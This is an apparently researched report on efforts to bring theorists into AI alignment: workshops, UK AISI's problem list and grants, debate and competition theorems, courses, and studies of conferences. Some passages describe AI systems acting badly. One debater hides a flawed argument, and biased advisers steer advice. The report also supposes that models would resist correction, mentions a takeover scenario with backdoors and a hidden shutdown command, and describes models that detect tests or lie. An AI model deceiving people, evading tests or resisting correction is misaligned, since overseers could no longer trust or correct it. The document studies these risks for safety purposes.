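Here a very short digest is enough. Remainders of powers repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps, so only the remainder of x on division by 20 matters, and that is 7. Anyone with the 7 can work out that 2^7 leaves 29 and 5^7 leaves 14, and do the same for any other base that shares no factor with 33.

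But finding the 7 required knowing the 20, which came from the factors of N. If N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to find that number without factoring N, and ordinary computers can't factor it in any reasonable time. Nobody knows an efficient way to get from the model to the other remainders either, although in principle the 29 determines the 14. Some other digest might still work, so the example doesn't settle the question. It would also fail against a quantum computer, which could factor N.

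Even a proven counterexample would have limited practical importance, since real training may be nothing like a function taken from cryptography. A positive answer would be more useful, because developers could learn from it what to save while training a model.

### A meeting, a list and a grant

UK AISI tried to provide people, problems and money together. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant program with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. It organized its problem list by discipline so that an economist or a complexity theorist could easily find the relevant problems. The list covered some fields in much more detail than others, which UK AISI attributed mainly to what its own teams and collaborators had been working on.

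The Alignment Project's complexity theory list, which includes the no-coincidence conjecture, summarizes each problem, explains why it matters, and gives some subproblems and suggested reading. Some subproblems are ready to work on. For example, the bound on how much computation Bob needs in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate method contains several factors, and a theorist could try to remove one or prove that it is necessary. Others are still intuitions, such as the idea that an accidental mistake in a debate does less damage than a deliberate one.

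The workshop Aaronson addressed was an invitation-only conference in central London that UK AISI organized with FAR.AI for October 29–31, 2025. Irving posted about it on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean (Irving 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*), offering some travel support and inviting people who had never worked on AI safety to ask for a place. When a reader asked, "Why complexity theory?", Irving replied with a link to the list.

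Irving's keynote took a position between the two sides. According to Lau's write-up, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he estimated that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. But he thought that well-posed problems motivate researchers, and that outsiders may not know which alignment problems matter or how their own tools apply. Someone therefore has to write the problems down in each discipline's language and note what each mathematical version leaves out. The program in Sydney, which opened the following week, also set out to find questions for mathematicians.

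The response to the grants suggests that there was no shortage of interested people. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. If the grants used all of the £27 million, they averaged about £450,000 per project. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), one award pays for five full-time researchers at a German institute to spend two years studying how models detect that they are being tested. UK AISI's staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before the final decision.

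UK AISI hasn't published a breakdown of why the other 740 or so applications failed, which would be very useful to know. If most had good problems and the money ran out, the field was short of funding, but if most came from capable people with vague proposals, it was short of well-posed problems.

It also hasn't published a list of conference guests to compare with the grant recipients, so there is no documented case of a theorist going from the London meeting to a grant. The program had opened about three months before the meeting, and some recipients may have applied before they met anyone there. Among people who had attended other meetings, Surya Ganguli is the closest to such a case. He lectured at the start of the Simons Institute's special year in 2024 and now has a grant with his Stanford colleague Eva Silverstein to test a training method whose results should be easier to predict.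 But he went there to teach, and nothing suggests that the visit led to the grant.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a smaller case that shows more clearly how a meeting can lead to a research problem. It recounts how someone with a background in statistical physics talked with Mike Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, at a workshop on AI and physics in New York. Winer later gave a talk at Yale and, over dinner there, suggested visiting ARC. The visitor spent two weeks at ARC on small projects that its researchers had chosen to suit a statistical physicist. The visit had not led to a job or grant by the time of the account, but the visitor hoped to keep working on the projects.

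ARC can hand over only part of its research to academics. *A Mike's-Eye View*, presumably by Winer, describes its work on estimating a network's average output as "great for parcelling out to academics". One academic could extend this work to transformers, for example, and another to a system from condensed matter physics. Applying the methods to real data still takes too much background to hand over, though the writer thinks ARC could separate out some pieces with more work. This suggests that the scarcest people may be those who know a research program well enough to divide it into problems for others.

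UK AISI ran its combination of meeting, list and grants for only one round. In a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the British government promised a second round that summer. By August, the program's home page, *The Alignment Project*, had a notice that UK AISI was unlikely to run anything similar in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and several colleagues had meanwhile left to start Resolution, then called Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in June in *Import AI 461*. Neither the notice nor the launch announcement connects their departure to the change of plan. Still, an academic who left London interested but needed a year to work out a proposal had no second round to enter.

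### When AI systems prove theorems

In 2026, AI systems began settling well-known open problems in mathematics. Resolution's founders cite the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An AI system disproved this, and according to the founders, it worked on its own through a large set of well-defined problems.

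Erdős had stated his conjecture precisely, so the system had a clear target. This supports the view that good questions are becoming scarcer than answers. *On the Hardness of Optimal CNOT Circuits* (Pavlogiannis, 2026) is an everyday example of a theorist stating the problem and an AI working out the proof. Pavlogiannis chose a family of circuits used in quantum computing and told Claude Opus 5.5 to prove that finding the smallest version of such a circuit is hard. He also had it simplify an older proof, told it what kind of argument to use, and took responsibility for the result.

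Resolution is betting on a similar division of labor. Its founders think that models can now do high-level mathematics, but that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of the subject. If they are right, an organizer should look for people who can turn a worry about AI into a precise statement. The failed first version of ARC's conjecture shows why the choice of statement matters. A model that had quickly found a checker for it would have solved the stated problem without explaining anything about neural networks.

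On the other hand, that quick solution would have shown ARC that its statement was wrong. Researchers often discover what they should have asked by attempting a proof, as when three theorists found the faulty definition of stability in the debate paper. Models that speed up these attempts could make good problems more plentiful. They may also learn to choose problems themselves. Resolution's founders think the best human researchers still have much better judgment about this, but don't expect that to last forever.

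Some alignment problems may not end in a proof. ARC suspects that its conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Researchers might find a checker that seems to work, but they would then have to decide whether to trust it without a proof. *Can we safely automate alignment research* begins with the same difficulty in evaluating research that AI systems produce, even when the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions fit a real AI system.

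This work needs experienced people, and Resolution's founders say a shortage of them is one thing holding back alignment funding. A bridging workshop can't fix this quickly, because the field is short of researchers who are ready to help found organizations, and Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring.

AI's progress in mathematics has mixed effects for newcomers. Murfet turned to alignment partly because he came to believe that machines might soon do his kind of work, and that is now easier for theorists to believe. But the small, self-contained problems that have been easiest to give visiting mathematicians are also the easiest to give a model. Organizers who relied on such problems may now have to offer guests the harder job of working out which questions to ask.

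## Whether theorists who come work on alignment or on their own subject

Theorists tend to ask questions that their own tools can answer. The worry about inviting them is that they will prove their usual sort of theorem and add "alignment" to the title. ILIAD's organizers reported a similar complaint, that academics avoid the hard problems. An organizer who only counted alignment papers by former guests would mistake a relabeled paper for a success.

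The usual reply is that theorists are invited because of those tools, not for advice on training neural networks. The organizers of a June 2026 workshop at STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, made this case in *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*. They argued that generative AI had advanced largely without theorists' ideas, but that cryptography, learning theory, statistics and social choice theory (the mathematics of collective decisions) were already producing practical tools for it. They expected more such tools.

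### What visitors to the Simons Institute wrote

Acknowledgments give a rough indication of what visitors work on, since authors often thank an institute that hosted them. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers thanking the Simons Institute found 52 different papers, but only three mentioned a stay there in the passages the searches displayed. Of those three, two are about how language models work, one is about trust and provenance, and none is about alignment proper.

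*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025), which began at the institute, compares ways of letting a model reason at length. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), which Yuchen Li and Andrej Risteski worked on partly as visitors, is about how often a language model has to consult a checker as it writes. The paper on provenance, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), is about recognizing a model from the order in which it ranks possible next tokens. Its acknowledgments don't date the visit, but Swabha Swayamdipta, one of the two visitors, co-organized a workshop in the special year, according to IVADO.

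Three papers are far too few to estimate a proportion. If a fifth of the special year's papers were about alignment, three picked at random would include none about half the time. The searches also covered only the Simons Institute, and they would miss authors who forgot to thank it or thanked it in a passage that wasn't displayed.

Acknowledgments are also less likely to capture organizers' work, because organizers have less reason to thank a program they ran. IVADO lists Surbhi Goel of the University of Pennsylvania, Shafi Goldwasser and Boaz Barak among the special year's organizers, and all three have worked on alignment or AI safety. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, including Goldwasser, 2025) found fundamental limits on what developers can achieve by filtering a language model's inputs and outputs. It is unclear how much of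 this work the special year influenced, since Barak, for example, was already at OpenAI.

### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A developer can use computing power to generate one long chain, or to generate many short ones and take a majority vote of their answers. Mirtaheri and colleagues asked how much this choice matters.

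Their test problem is finding a route through a network. The model gets a list of connections, a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which is reachable from the start. In the simplest case, the network is two separate paths. If each has length 100, a search that looks up one point's neighbors at a time can always find the answer in 99 lookups. With 49 or fewer, it is right exactly half the time. Experiments with leading reasoning models showed a similar threshold, below which majority voting didn't help.

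A harder network has a series of forks. At each fork, two corridors lead to the next, one twice as long as the other, and they look the same from the entrance. Suppose there are 20 forks and a chain has room for only the short corridor each time. It gets through only if it guesses right at every fork, which has at best about a one-in-a-million chance. Otherwise it has to pick a destination at random. A majority vote would need about 200 billion of these chains to reach the right answer two times in three. By the paper's theorem, a single chain three times as long succeeds at least about 92% of the time.

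This exponential gap depends on a simplified picture of a transformer, in which each step of the chain looks up one point's neighbors. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons for this picture but don't prove that it holds. Another of their theorems applies to transformers directly, but only to chains of a fixed short length, and it assumes an unproved conjecture from complexity theory. In the experiments, too, both a small transformer trained for the task and a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 needed many more chains to make up for a small cut in chain length.

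A company could use this result to decide how to spend its computing budget. But the result isn't alignment work, because it doesn't depend on the model's aims. The theorem holds whether or not the model would deceive its developers.

Someone could try to use the theorem in an alignment argument, since if hard problems force a model to write out a long chain, people might be able to read it and catch a bad plan. The argument would need a further result, because the theorem only sets a minimum length for the chain, and a long chain can still be misleading.

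### A debate about prime numbers

The debate method that Irving discussed in Berkeley also uses complexity theory, but it began with a failure that alignment researchers had encountered themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this failure, the obfuscated arguments problem, with prime numbers. Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters learn from a quick test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor.

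Bob can't find the false claim without factoring the number, which would take far too long, so in the new method he estimates probabilities instead. Suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, so if Alice picks a true one, he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his error drops to about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the mistake earns her very little.

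The rewards also protect Alice when she is honest. The stakes rise each round, and in the last round a human judge settles a question small enough to check. Bob can give false probabilities for a while, but eventually he has to contradict himself or the judge. Alice then wins more than she has lost.

The guarantee is that if training finds the best strategy for Alice against a Bob who adapts to her, she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error allowance. She must know the answers to the smaller questions, and her arguments must be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If ρ is 4 and each supporting claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong at most 20% of the time. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. By contrast, an argument with 100 steps that must all be true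 has ρ = 100.

Even stable arguments may give a weak training signal. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds in which the argument is divided. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, that is about one four-millionth of the largest possible reward in the final round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked. But if her payoff were as low as this bound, developers might need an impractical number of debates to distinguish it from zero.

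No meeting seems to have started this project. According to IVADO, Piliouras and Irving spoke about debate on consecutive days of the April 2025 workshop, and their paper appeared two months later. But Brown-Cohen had already published a debate protocol with coauthors in 2024, and the new paper's acknowledgments don't mention any meeting. The workshop did give them a useful chance to present the work to other theorists.

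### Competition between misaligned models

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that no company manages to align its model. They ask whether a user could make several misaligned models compete and still do as well as with an aligned one.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI advisers made by drug companies. Suppose there are four companies, each with one drug. Every adviser aims for the patient to recover, but it also favors its own company's drug, by the same amount in each case. Exactly one adviser favors each drug, so averaging the advisers' goals adds the same amount to every drug and the preferences cancel out. The average ranks the drugs as the doctor would, although no single adviser does.

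The general assumption is that some weighted mixture of the models' goals comes close to the user's. Mathematically, the user's utility function lies near the convex hull of the models' utility functions. Adding a model with different goals can only make the assumption easier to satisfy.

In the version with the fewest other assumptions, the doctor tests all the advisers and signs a contract with the one that serves patients best. Suppose all four give biased advice, and the doctor has signed with the least biased. A company that switched to honest advice would win the contract, and patients would do better. The average of the advisers' goals matches the doctor's, so the switch would also be better for the companies on average, and at least one of them must prefer the honest outcome to the present one. That company has a reason to switch, so the biased arrangement can't last. Collina and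 colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its model alone, the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model.

They also prove results for a user who talks to all the models before deciding. These results further require that a perfectly aligned model could have taught the user which action is best or, in a version for less calculating users, roughly how good each action is.

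To test whether good mixtures exist, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as the human's. They reworded its instructions 100 times to create imperfect copies. The best mixture of the copies matched the original much more closely than any single copy did. They found the same with movie ratings and with real people's answers to opinion surveys. A mixture can never do worse than the best single model, since it can give that model all the weight, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The researchers also needed the human's answers to find the mixture. A user with a hard question doesn't have those answers, although the theorems only require that a good mixture exists.

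Mixtures help when the models' errors cancel. If all four advisers prefer patented drugs to a cheap generic by the same amount, so does every mixture of them. Companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, so some shared errors seem likely. These may include the errors that matter most for alignment, for instance if many models would rather people couldn't correct them. Christiano's takeover scenario in San Francisco involved systems acting together, while a Nash equilibrium considers only what each provider could gain by acting alone. The doctor also has to work out which adviser serves patients best, even though a capable model might recognize the test.

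The mathematics extends Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics about how an informed party can influence someone else's decision. Roth, a coauthor and Penn theorist known for work on privacy and fairness in algorithms, had already worked with Collina and Goel. He lists an earlier STOC 2025 paper with them on protocols for reaching agreement. Goel's role as an organizer is the only known link between the competition paper and the Simons special year.

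### When a theorem counts as alignment work

Titles are a poor guide, and experts disagree about what counts as alignment work. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, a course on controlling future systems, leaves out deliberate misuse, tracking where content comes from, and combining people's conflicting preferences. By this standard, the paper on token rankings isn't alignment work. The standard also excludes two of the questions that the STOC workshop's organizers listed: how to verify that AI generated something and how to align AI with society's diverse preferences.

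A looser test is to imagine a model that reliably does what its designers and users intend, and ask whether the theorem would still be worth proving. *Let Me Think!* would be just as useful, so by this test it isn't alignment work. The debate and competition theorems would lose most of their purpose, since they deal with systems that may mislead people. But the test is hard to apply to a theorem that doesn't mention AI, such as one about reversible circuits.

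A better test is whether anyone working on alignment would act differently if the theorem were false. Even the circuit version of the no-coincidence conjecture passes, because ARC might change direction if someone refuted it. Prover-estimator debate also passes, since researchers had to reconsider which arguments the method could handle when the original definition of stability turned out to be wrong. The competition result is a closer call. In its present form, it would probably matter more to a regulator worried about a monopoly in AI than to someone training a model.

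By this standard, familiar tools don't count against a paper, so the reply to the original worry is largely right. But theorists still have to find out what alignment researchers would do with an answer before they spend a year looking for it, and a meeting is a good place to ask.

### Alignment in theory departments

The June 2026 workshop suggests that some theorists are taking up alignment within their own field. STOC's *Workshops* lists eight workshops at that year's conference. Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty organized the one on trustworthy and interpretable AI, which ran for three mornings in Salt Lake City. Another was on large language models from the perspective of theoretical computer science, and a third, on the last day, was on the question "Can AI do Theory?" Alignment was only one of several questions in one workshop, and as in the Simons special year, there was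 more on understanding and trusting models than on controlling them.

Courses may be a better sign, because a professor has to teach the subject for a whole semester and students may later write theses on it. In fall 2026, Roth was teaching a graduate course at Penn called "The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment". Roth is also a research scientist at Resolution, which Murfet and Irving helped found. Of the 25 most recent papers on Roth's list, four have "alignment" in their titles, and eight have a form of the word "calibration", which concerns whether predicted probabilities match what happens. Roth seems to have taken up alignment while continuing an existing research program. This may be the most that organizers can expect from an established theorist, who can still supervise students in the new subject.

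Barak offered a similar graduate course on AI safety, *CS 2881R*, at Harvard in fall 2025 and required students to be proficient with proofs. In Toronto, the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* describes another, a fall 2026 course by Yevgeny Liokumovich for up to 60 students, who are meant to finish with a viable research project of their own. Its weekly topics include scalable oversight, formal guarantees and mathematical models of agency.

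The Toronto course also shows that material from meetings can reach a university. Its suggested readings include the curriculum of ILIAD's intensive course, and it points students to lecture notes by Roger Grosse, Lionel Levine and Barak, who all gave lightning talks at the first Alignment Workshop in 2023.

However, a special-topics course can easily disappear. Hazan's *Teaching* lists a Princeton seminar on AI safety and alignment in fall 2023 but no later offering, and Hazan returned to theoretical machine learning in spring 2026. A department that kept such a course after the professor who started it had moved on to something else would be more convincing evidence.

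## Whether meetings cause people to enter the field

Alignment meetings may persuade academics to enter the field, or they may mainly gather people who were already entering it, and both can be partly true of the same meeting. One way to find out is to follow individual attendees over time. Another is to look at other sciences, where researchers have separated the effect of a meeting from the effect of who attended.

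### The speakers of February 2023

The 25 speakers at the first Alignment Workshop are the easiest guests to track, because Ngo published their names and talk titles. The table groups them by what they mainly worked on at the time. The last column counts how many of those from outside alignment had a public role in the field in 2025 or 2026, such as a job, paper, course, safety workshop talk or advisory post.

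| Main work in February 2023 | Speakers | Count | Public role in alignment, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment or AI safety | Aaronson, Bowman, Christiano, Cotra, Hendrycks, Leike, Olah, Perez, Steinhardt, Stuhlmüller | 10 | Not counted, because they had already entered |
| A neighboring subject | Brown, Conitzer, Grosse, Kim, Kolter, Madry, Niekum, Wattenberg | 8 | 3 (Conitzer, Grosse, Kolter) |
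| Another subject | Barak, Levine, Liang, Pavlick, Sohl-Dickstein, Sutskever, Wei | 7 | 4 (Barak, Levine, Sohl-Dickstein, Sutskever) |

Some of these placements are debatable. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum studied how machines can learn what people want both before and after the workshop, and many researchers would call that work alignment. Lionel Levine is in the last column only because the Toronto course on AI safety recommends his lecture notes. People missing from that column may still have worked on the subject. Aleksander Madry, for example, ran OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks from late 2023 until mid-2024, and Been Kim and Martin Wattenberg work on interpretability, which alignment researchers use.

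The workshop might have brought at most five of its 25 speakers into alignment. If the ten who had entered the field before the workshop all stayed, an organizer could report that 17 speakers, or 68%, were involved in alignment two or three years later. Of the other seven, Ilya Sutskever gave the opening talk and was trying to persuade everyone else, and Vincent Conitzer came to describe a laboratory for cooperative AI that he already had. The remaining five had each prepared a talk on a related question before arriving.

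Some speakers later wrote papers together. Boaz Barak and Jason Wei, who both gave lightning talks on the first day, were among the coauthors of OpenAI's 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, a way of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. In 2026 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published experiments on the subject of his talk, whether more intelligent agents behave less coherently, with several coauthors, including Ethan Perez, another speaker from the first day. These papers are weak evidence that the meeting led to joint work, the fourth rung of the ladder. By then Barak and Wei were both at OpenAI, and Sohl-Dickstein and Perez were both at Anthropic, so each pair could have started working together without the workshop.

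### Barak: a theorist already on his way

Barak is the most promising example of a convert. He became known for his work in complexity theory and cryptography. According to his online profile, he now belongs to OpenAI's alignment team while remaining a professor at Harvard. He also teaches a course on AI safety. His position changed greatly between 2022 and 2026, and the workshop came near the start of that change.

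The change had begun earlier, though, when Barak moved from classical theory toward machine learning. *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning* describes an MIT seminar on questions such as why neural networks generalize, coordinated with a "sister seminar" he taught at Harvard. By late 2022, he was also debating alignment online. He doubted some of the more dramatic accounts of AI takeover but supported alignment research. He was interested in whether a system trained on short-term objectives could develop long-term goals, and whether developers could prevent this without making the system less useful. The question appealed to him partly because a time horizon might be easier to define than human values.

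In his lightning talk in San Francisco, he urged researchers to focus on the medium term, which sounds like the same line of thought. The workshop gave him an audience for a position he already held. It may also have sharpened his views or introduced him to future colleagues, but he doesn't say so in anything he has published about the course.

The Harvard course also had a predecessor with a similar title. Harvard (2025), the university's evaluation report, gives the course's official title as "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety", and the earlier deep learning course was also known as "Topics in the Foundations of Machine Learning". Barak seems to have used an existing slot in the curriculum to teach alignment. Other professors could do the same, which is much easier than getting a department to approve a new course.

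Students had to apply to Barak's AI safety course at Harvard by submitting a "Homework Zero" before the semester, according to his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). He planned 13 lectures, each with an experiment that a group of students would run and present. In one experiment, students would give models impossible tasks or conflicting objectives and show how this led to lying. For the final project, students did original research. One group, listed in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden traits from seemingly unrelated training data.

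The evaluation went to 65 people, and 35 of them gave the course an overall rating. Of those 35, 80% called it excellent or very good. Its average score was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, recommends that other universities try something similar and shares the materials. The course ran again in fall 2026. Barak's blog has students' notes on guest lectures by John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones.

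None of the ten guest lecturers named on the 2025 schedule had spoken at the San Francisco workshop. In a comment on *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak said he had more success inviting people from OpenAI, partly because he knew who there would suit the course. His job therefore seems to have been a more useful source of contacts for the course than the workshop, though the guest list is only a rough guide to which contacts mattered.

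Barak wrote that he would count it a great success if graduates of his course worked on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. But the course has its own selection effect, so to tell whether it caused them to enter the field, he would also need to follow the applicants he turned away.

### Liang: a researcher who kept his subject

Percy Liang of Stanford spoke in San Francisco about transparency and standards for evaluating language models. Three months earlier, his group had released HELM, a broad set of tests for such models. Since then, the group has scored AI developers on how much they disclose about their models, and in 2025 Liang launched Marin, a project that builds language models in the open. This later work continues and extends the research he was already doing before the talk.

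Two days of talks don't seem to have changed Liang's direction, but it would be harsh to call his attendance a failure. He was already providing good evaluations and open models to study, both of which alignment researchers need, and the workshop may have helped him learn what they needed. If it did, the effect would be a different test in a benchmark or a different question on a disclosure form, which wouldn't show up in a count of career changes.

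### Aaronson: an apparent success that came first

Judged only by what he did afterwards, including the alignment group he is building in Texas, Scott Aaronson would be the workshop's best result.

Aaronson began his leave at OpenAI in 2022, before the workshop, so the workshop can't have caused him to enter the field. His topic also hardly changed, since the hidden shutdown command he discussed in 2025 is a version of the backdoors he spoke about in San Francisco.

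His case is easy to classify because he changed jobs before the meeting. If he had spent the previous year reading about alignment without changing jobs, the meeting would appear to have brought him into the field. Some of the people in the lower two rows of the table may have been reading about alignment in this way before they attended.

### What else happened around the workshop

OpenAI released ChatGPT three months before the workshop and GPT-4 two weeks after it, so any researcher who started to take powerful AI more seriously in the spring of 2023 had several reasons to do so. Bengio attributed his own change of mind largely to ChatGPT. A talk about future systems was also probably more persuasive to an audience that had been using ChatGPT all winter.

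AI companies were also hiring. Barak joined OpenAI, and Sohl-Dickstein moved from Google to Anthropic. A job makes it easier to work on alignment than two days of talks do, because it provides a salary, colleagues and access to models. Grants can help professors do this work while staying at universities. A workshop may lead to either one by introducing a professor to a future employer or funder. If that happened in San Francisco, the people involved haven't described it publicly.

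The speakers' careers also can't show how many of the other guests the workshop brought into the field, because organizers chose speakers who had something to say about alignment or a nearby subject. The other guests, about 55 people if the total of 80 includes the speakers, were probably less committed, so a smaller share of them may have gone on to work in the field. But a workshop has more opportunity to change the minds of people who haven't thought much about its subject.

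### Random rooms at Harvard Medical School

Researchers could separate the effect of a meeting from the interests of its guests by randomly choosing who meets whom. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, did this with medical researchers in 2012. Harvard was offering $800,000 for projects that applied advanced imaging, such as new kinds of MRI, to unsolved medical problems. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events.

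The 402 participants each went to a randomly assigned room of about 30 to 40 people. Every participant had a poster that answered three questions about a research idea. For 45 minutes, half the room stood beside their posters while the others walked around, and then they switched. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all three nights. People in different rooms therefore had almost the same written information about one another as people in the same room, and the main difference was whether they'd had a chance to talk.

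Applications were due about five weeks later, and each needed at least two people. Of the pairs who had been in the same room, 0.28% applied together, which is 75% higher than the 0.16% for pairs who had attended on the same night but in different rooms. Both rates are low because most pairs of researchers never work together.

Nineteen same-room pairs applied together. Boudreau and colleagues calculated that about eleven would have done so anyway, so the sessions produced roughly eight additional pairs among some 400 people. Because these numbers are so small, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the researchers' range for the increase runs from 4% to 112%. Even the lower end may be too optimistic, because the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level in their simplest analysis.

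Sharing a room raised the rate of joint applications from 0.35% to 0.94% for pairs in the same clinical area, but its estimated effect on pairs in different areas was almost zero. Past collaboration mattered far more than sharing a room.

### Six years later

People who submit a joint application don't necessarily go on to do research together. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, tracked the publications from 2013 to 2018 of the 306 participants whose electronic badges, which recorded face-to-face conversations, had worked properly. On average, two people who had shared a room published no more papers together than two who hadn't.

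The effect of a conversation may depend on how much a pair's clinical areas overlap. Lane and colleagues estimated that a conversation led to about 1.2 additional joint papers for pairs whose areas partly overlapped, about one fewer for pairs in exactly the same area, and no meaningful difference for pairs with no area in common. But only about 300 pairs (1.9%) partly overlapped, and the range for their gain is −0.2 to 2.6 papers, so there may have been no gain.

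Some evidence also suggested that people picked up new topics. Lane and colleagues used the subject keywords that librarians attach to medical papers to measure how often one researcher's old keywords appeared in the other's new papers. For pairs who already shared a moderate number of keywords, conversation raised this rate from about 4% to nearly 8%, or roughly six keywords per person. This result is closer to what alignment organizers want than a joint grant application, because it suggests that a short meeting can influence what people study as well as whom they study it with.

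Same-room pairs were also more likely to publish in imaging journals (21% versus 6%), which supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. They seem to be percentages of 48 and 169 different journals, so each represents only about ten journals. All the participants had come to apply for imaging grants, and 42% of the original group already described themselves as imaging specialists.

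### A conference that never took place

A hurricane made a much larger test possible. The American Political Science Association (APSA) canceled its August 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice as Hurricane Isaac approached. It had already published the full program, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, could identify thousands of people who had intended to meet but didn't, for a reason unrelated to their research.

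They checked how often people on the program later wrote papers with one another, leaving out coauthors who were due to present together. They compared the change in 2012 with the change at another large political science conference, which took place as usual that April. If political scientists in general had started collaborating less, the rate should have fallen at both. The data covered four years of both conferences and 17,467 people.

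The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later coauthoring a paper with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The drop was clearest for coauthors at different universities, who have fewer other chances to meet. As at Harvard, people with similar interests gained most from meeting. Each conference had dozens of broad themes, and the cancellation roughly halved the chance of collaborating with someone from the same theme. Campos and colleagues couldn't detect an effect on collaborations between people from different themes.

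The cancellation also had no detectable effect on how many papers people published. Those who missed the conference seem to have written with somebody else instead. When two people from the canceled program did publish together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on average, which suggests that conferences help people find better coauthors.

This evidence is stronger than any from alignment workshops, but it comes from one canceled meeting in one discipline. The program also listed coauthors who may never have planned to attend, so the measured effect is probably too small. The association's job interviews were canceled along with the talks, but Campos and colleagues looked for signs that this explained the result and found none.

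### Changing subject as well as partner

Both studies found the clearest effects among people with similar interests, so they give little reason to expect many joint papers from meetings between strangers in distant fields. A complexity theorist who meets an alignment researcher has to learn a new subject before they can work together, while a political scientist who meets a new coauthor at a conference already shares a subject with them.

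They give more reason to invite people from neighboring subjects, like the eight in the middle row of the table. A specialist in adversarial attacks or preference learning already shares some methods and vocabulary with alignment researchers. The follow-up at Harvard also suggests that partial overlap may work best, although the evidence is thin. Organizers who want people from more distant fields could create overlap in advance, for instance by sending each guest a problem stated in their own field's terms, as UK AISI did with its lists.

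Grant money may also affect how many collaborations a meeting produces. The Harvard participants had a grant to apply for, a deadline and a rule that nobody could apply alone. A group of 80 contains 3,160 possible pairs, so the difference Boudreau and colleagues found would amount to about four additional joint applications. An alignment workshop that offered no grant would probably lead to fewer new collaborations. FAR.AI's 2026 workshop on verification was closer to the Harvard design because it offered quick grants, with applications due three weeks later.

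In one respect, the hurricane study is more encouraging for alignment than it first appears. If a conference changes whom people write with but not how much they write, political science as a whole may gain little. But alignment gains even if guests publish the same number of papers, provided that some of them are now about alignment.

### A lottery for the last places

None of this shows whether a particular alignment workshop brings people into the field. A lottery could show this at any meeting with more suitable applicants than places. Organizers would accept the applicants they were sure about, decline those who were clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the borderline applicants, whom they can't rank with much confidence anyway.

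Campos and colleagues mention CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors in economics, which researchers evaluated with a randomized trial that tracked publications and grants. ILIAD could have run a similar trial in 2024, when it had many more applicants than places, and so could FAR.AI with some of the people who ask to attend its workshops.

Before the draw, organizers should record each applicant's field, earlier alignment papers and stated plans. Two years later, someone who doesn't know who won a place should search for each applicant's papers, grants, courses and students' theses on alignment. Public records are better than a survey because people who enjoyed the workshop would be more likely to answer. The comparison should include everyone who won a place, even those who couldn't come. Leaving them out would bring back the selection effect, since the people who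 make time for a workshop are probably the most interested.

One workshop would be too small to show whether attending makes people more likely to enter the field. Suppose 100 borderline applicants compete for 50 places, and two years later ten of the winners and five of the losers are working on alignment. The workshop appears to have doubled the rate of entry, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 20%, organizers would need about 200 people in each group. They could reach that number by pooling results from four such workshops, if they all agreed in advance on what to measure.

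Some applicants who lost the lottery would go to another workshop or watch the recordings, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The lottery would also measure the effect only on borderline applicants. Organizers would admit the people they most want, such as a Turing Award winner, without a draw, and those people might respond quite differently.

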